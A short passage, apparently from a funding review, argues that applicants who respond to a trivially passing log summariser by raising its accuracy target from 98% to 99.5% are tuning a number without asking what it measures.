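The applicants' response to the lazy solution could also be a reason not to fund them. Suppose they raised the target from 98% to 99.5%. A summariser that always wrote "Nothing unusual happened" would then fail, but one that missed half of the bad logs and raised no false alarms would pass. Applicants who were satisfied with that would be adjusting a number without asking what it was supposed to measure. They would probably spend a year's funding making similar adjustments.
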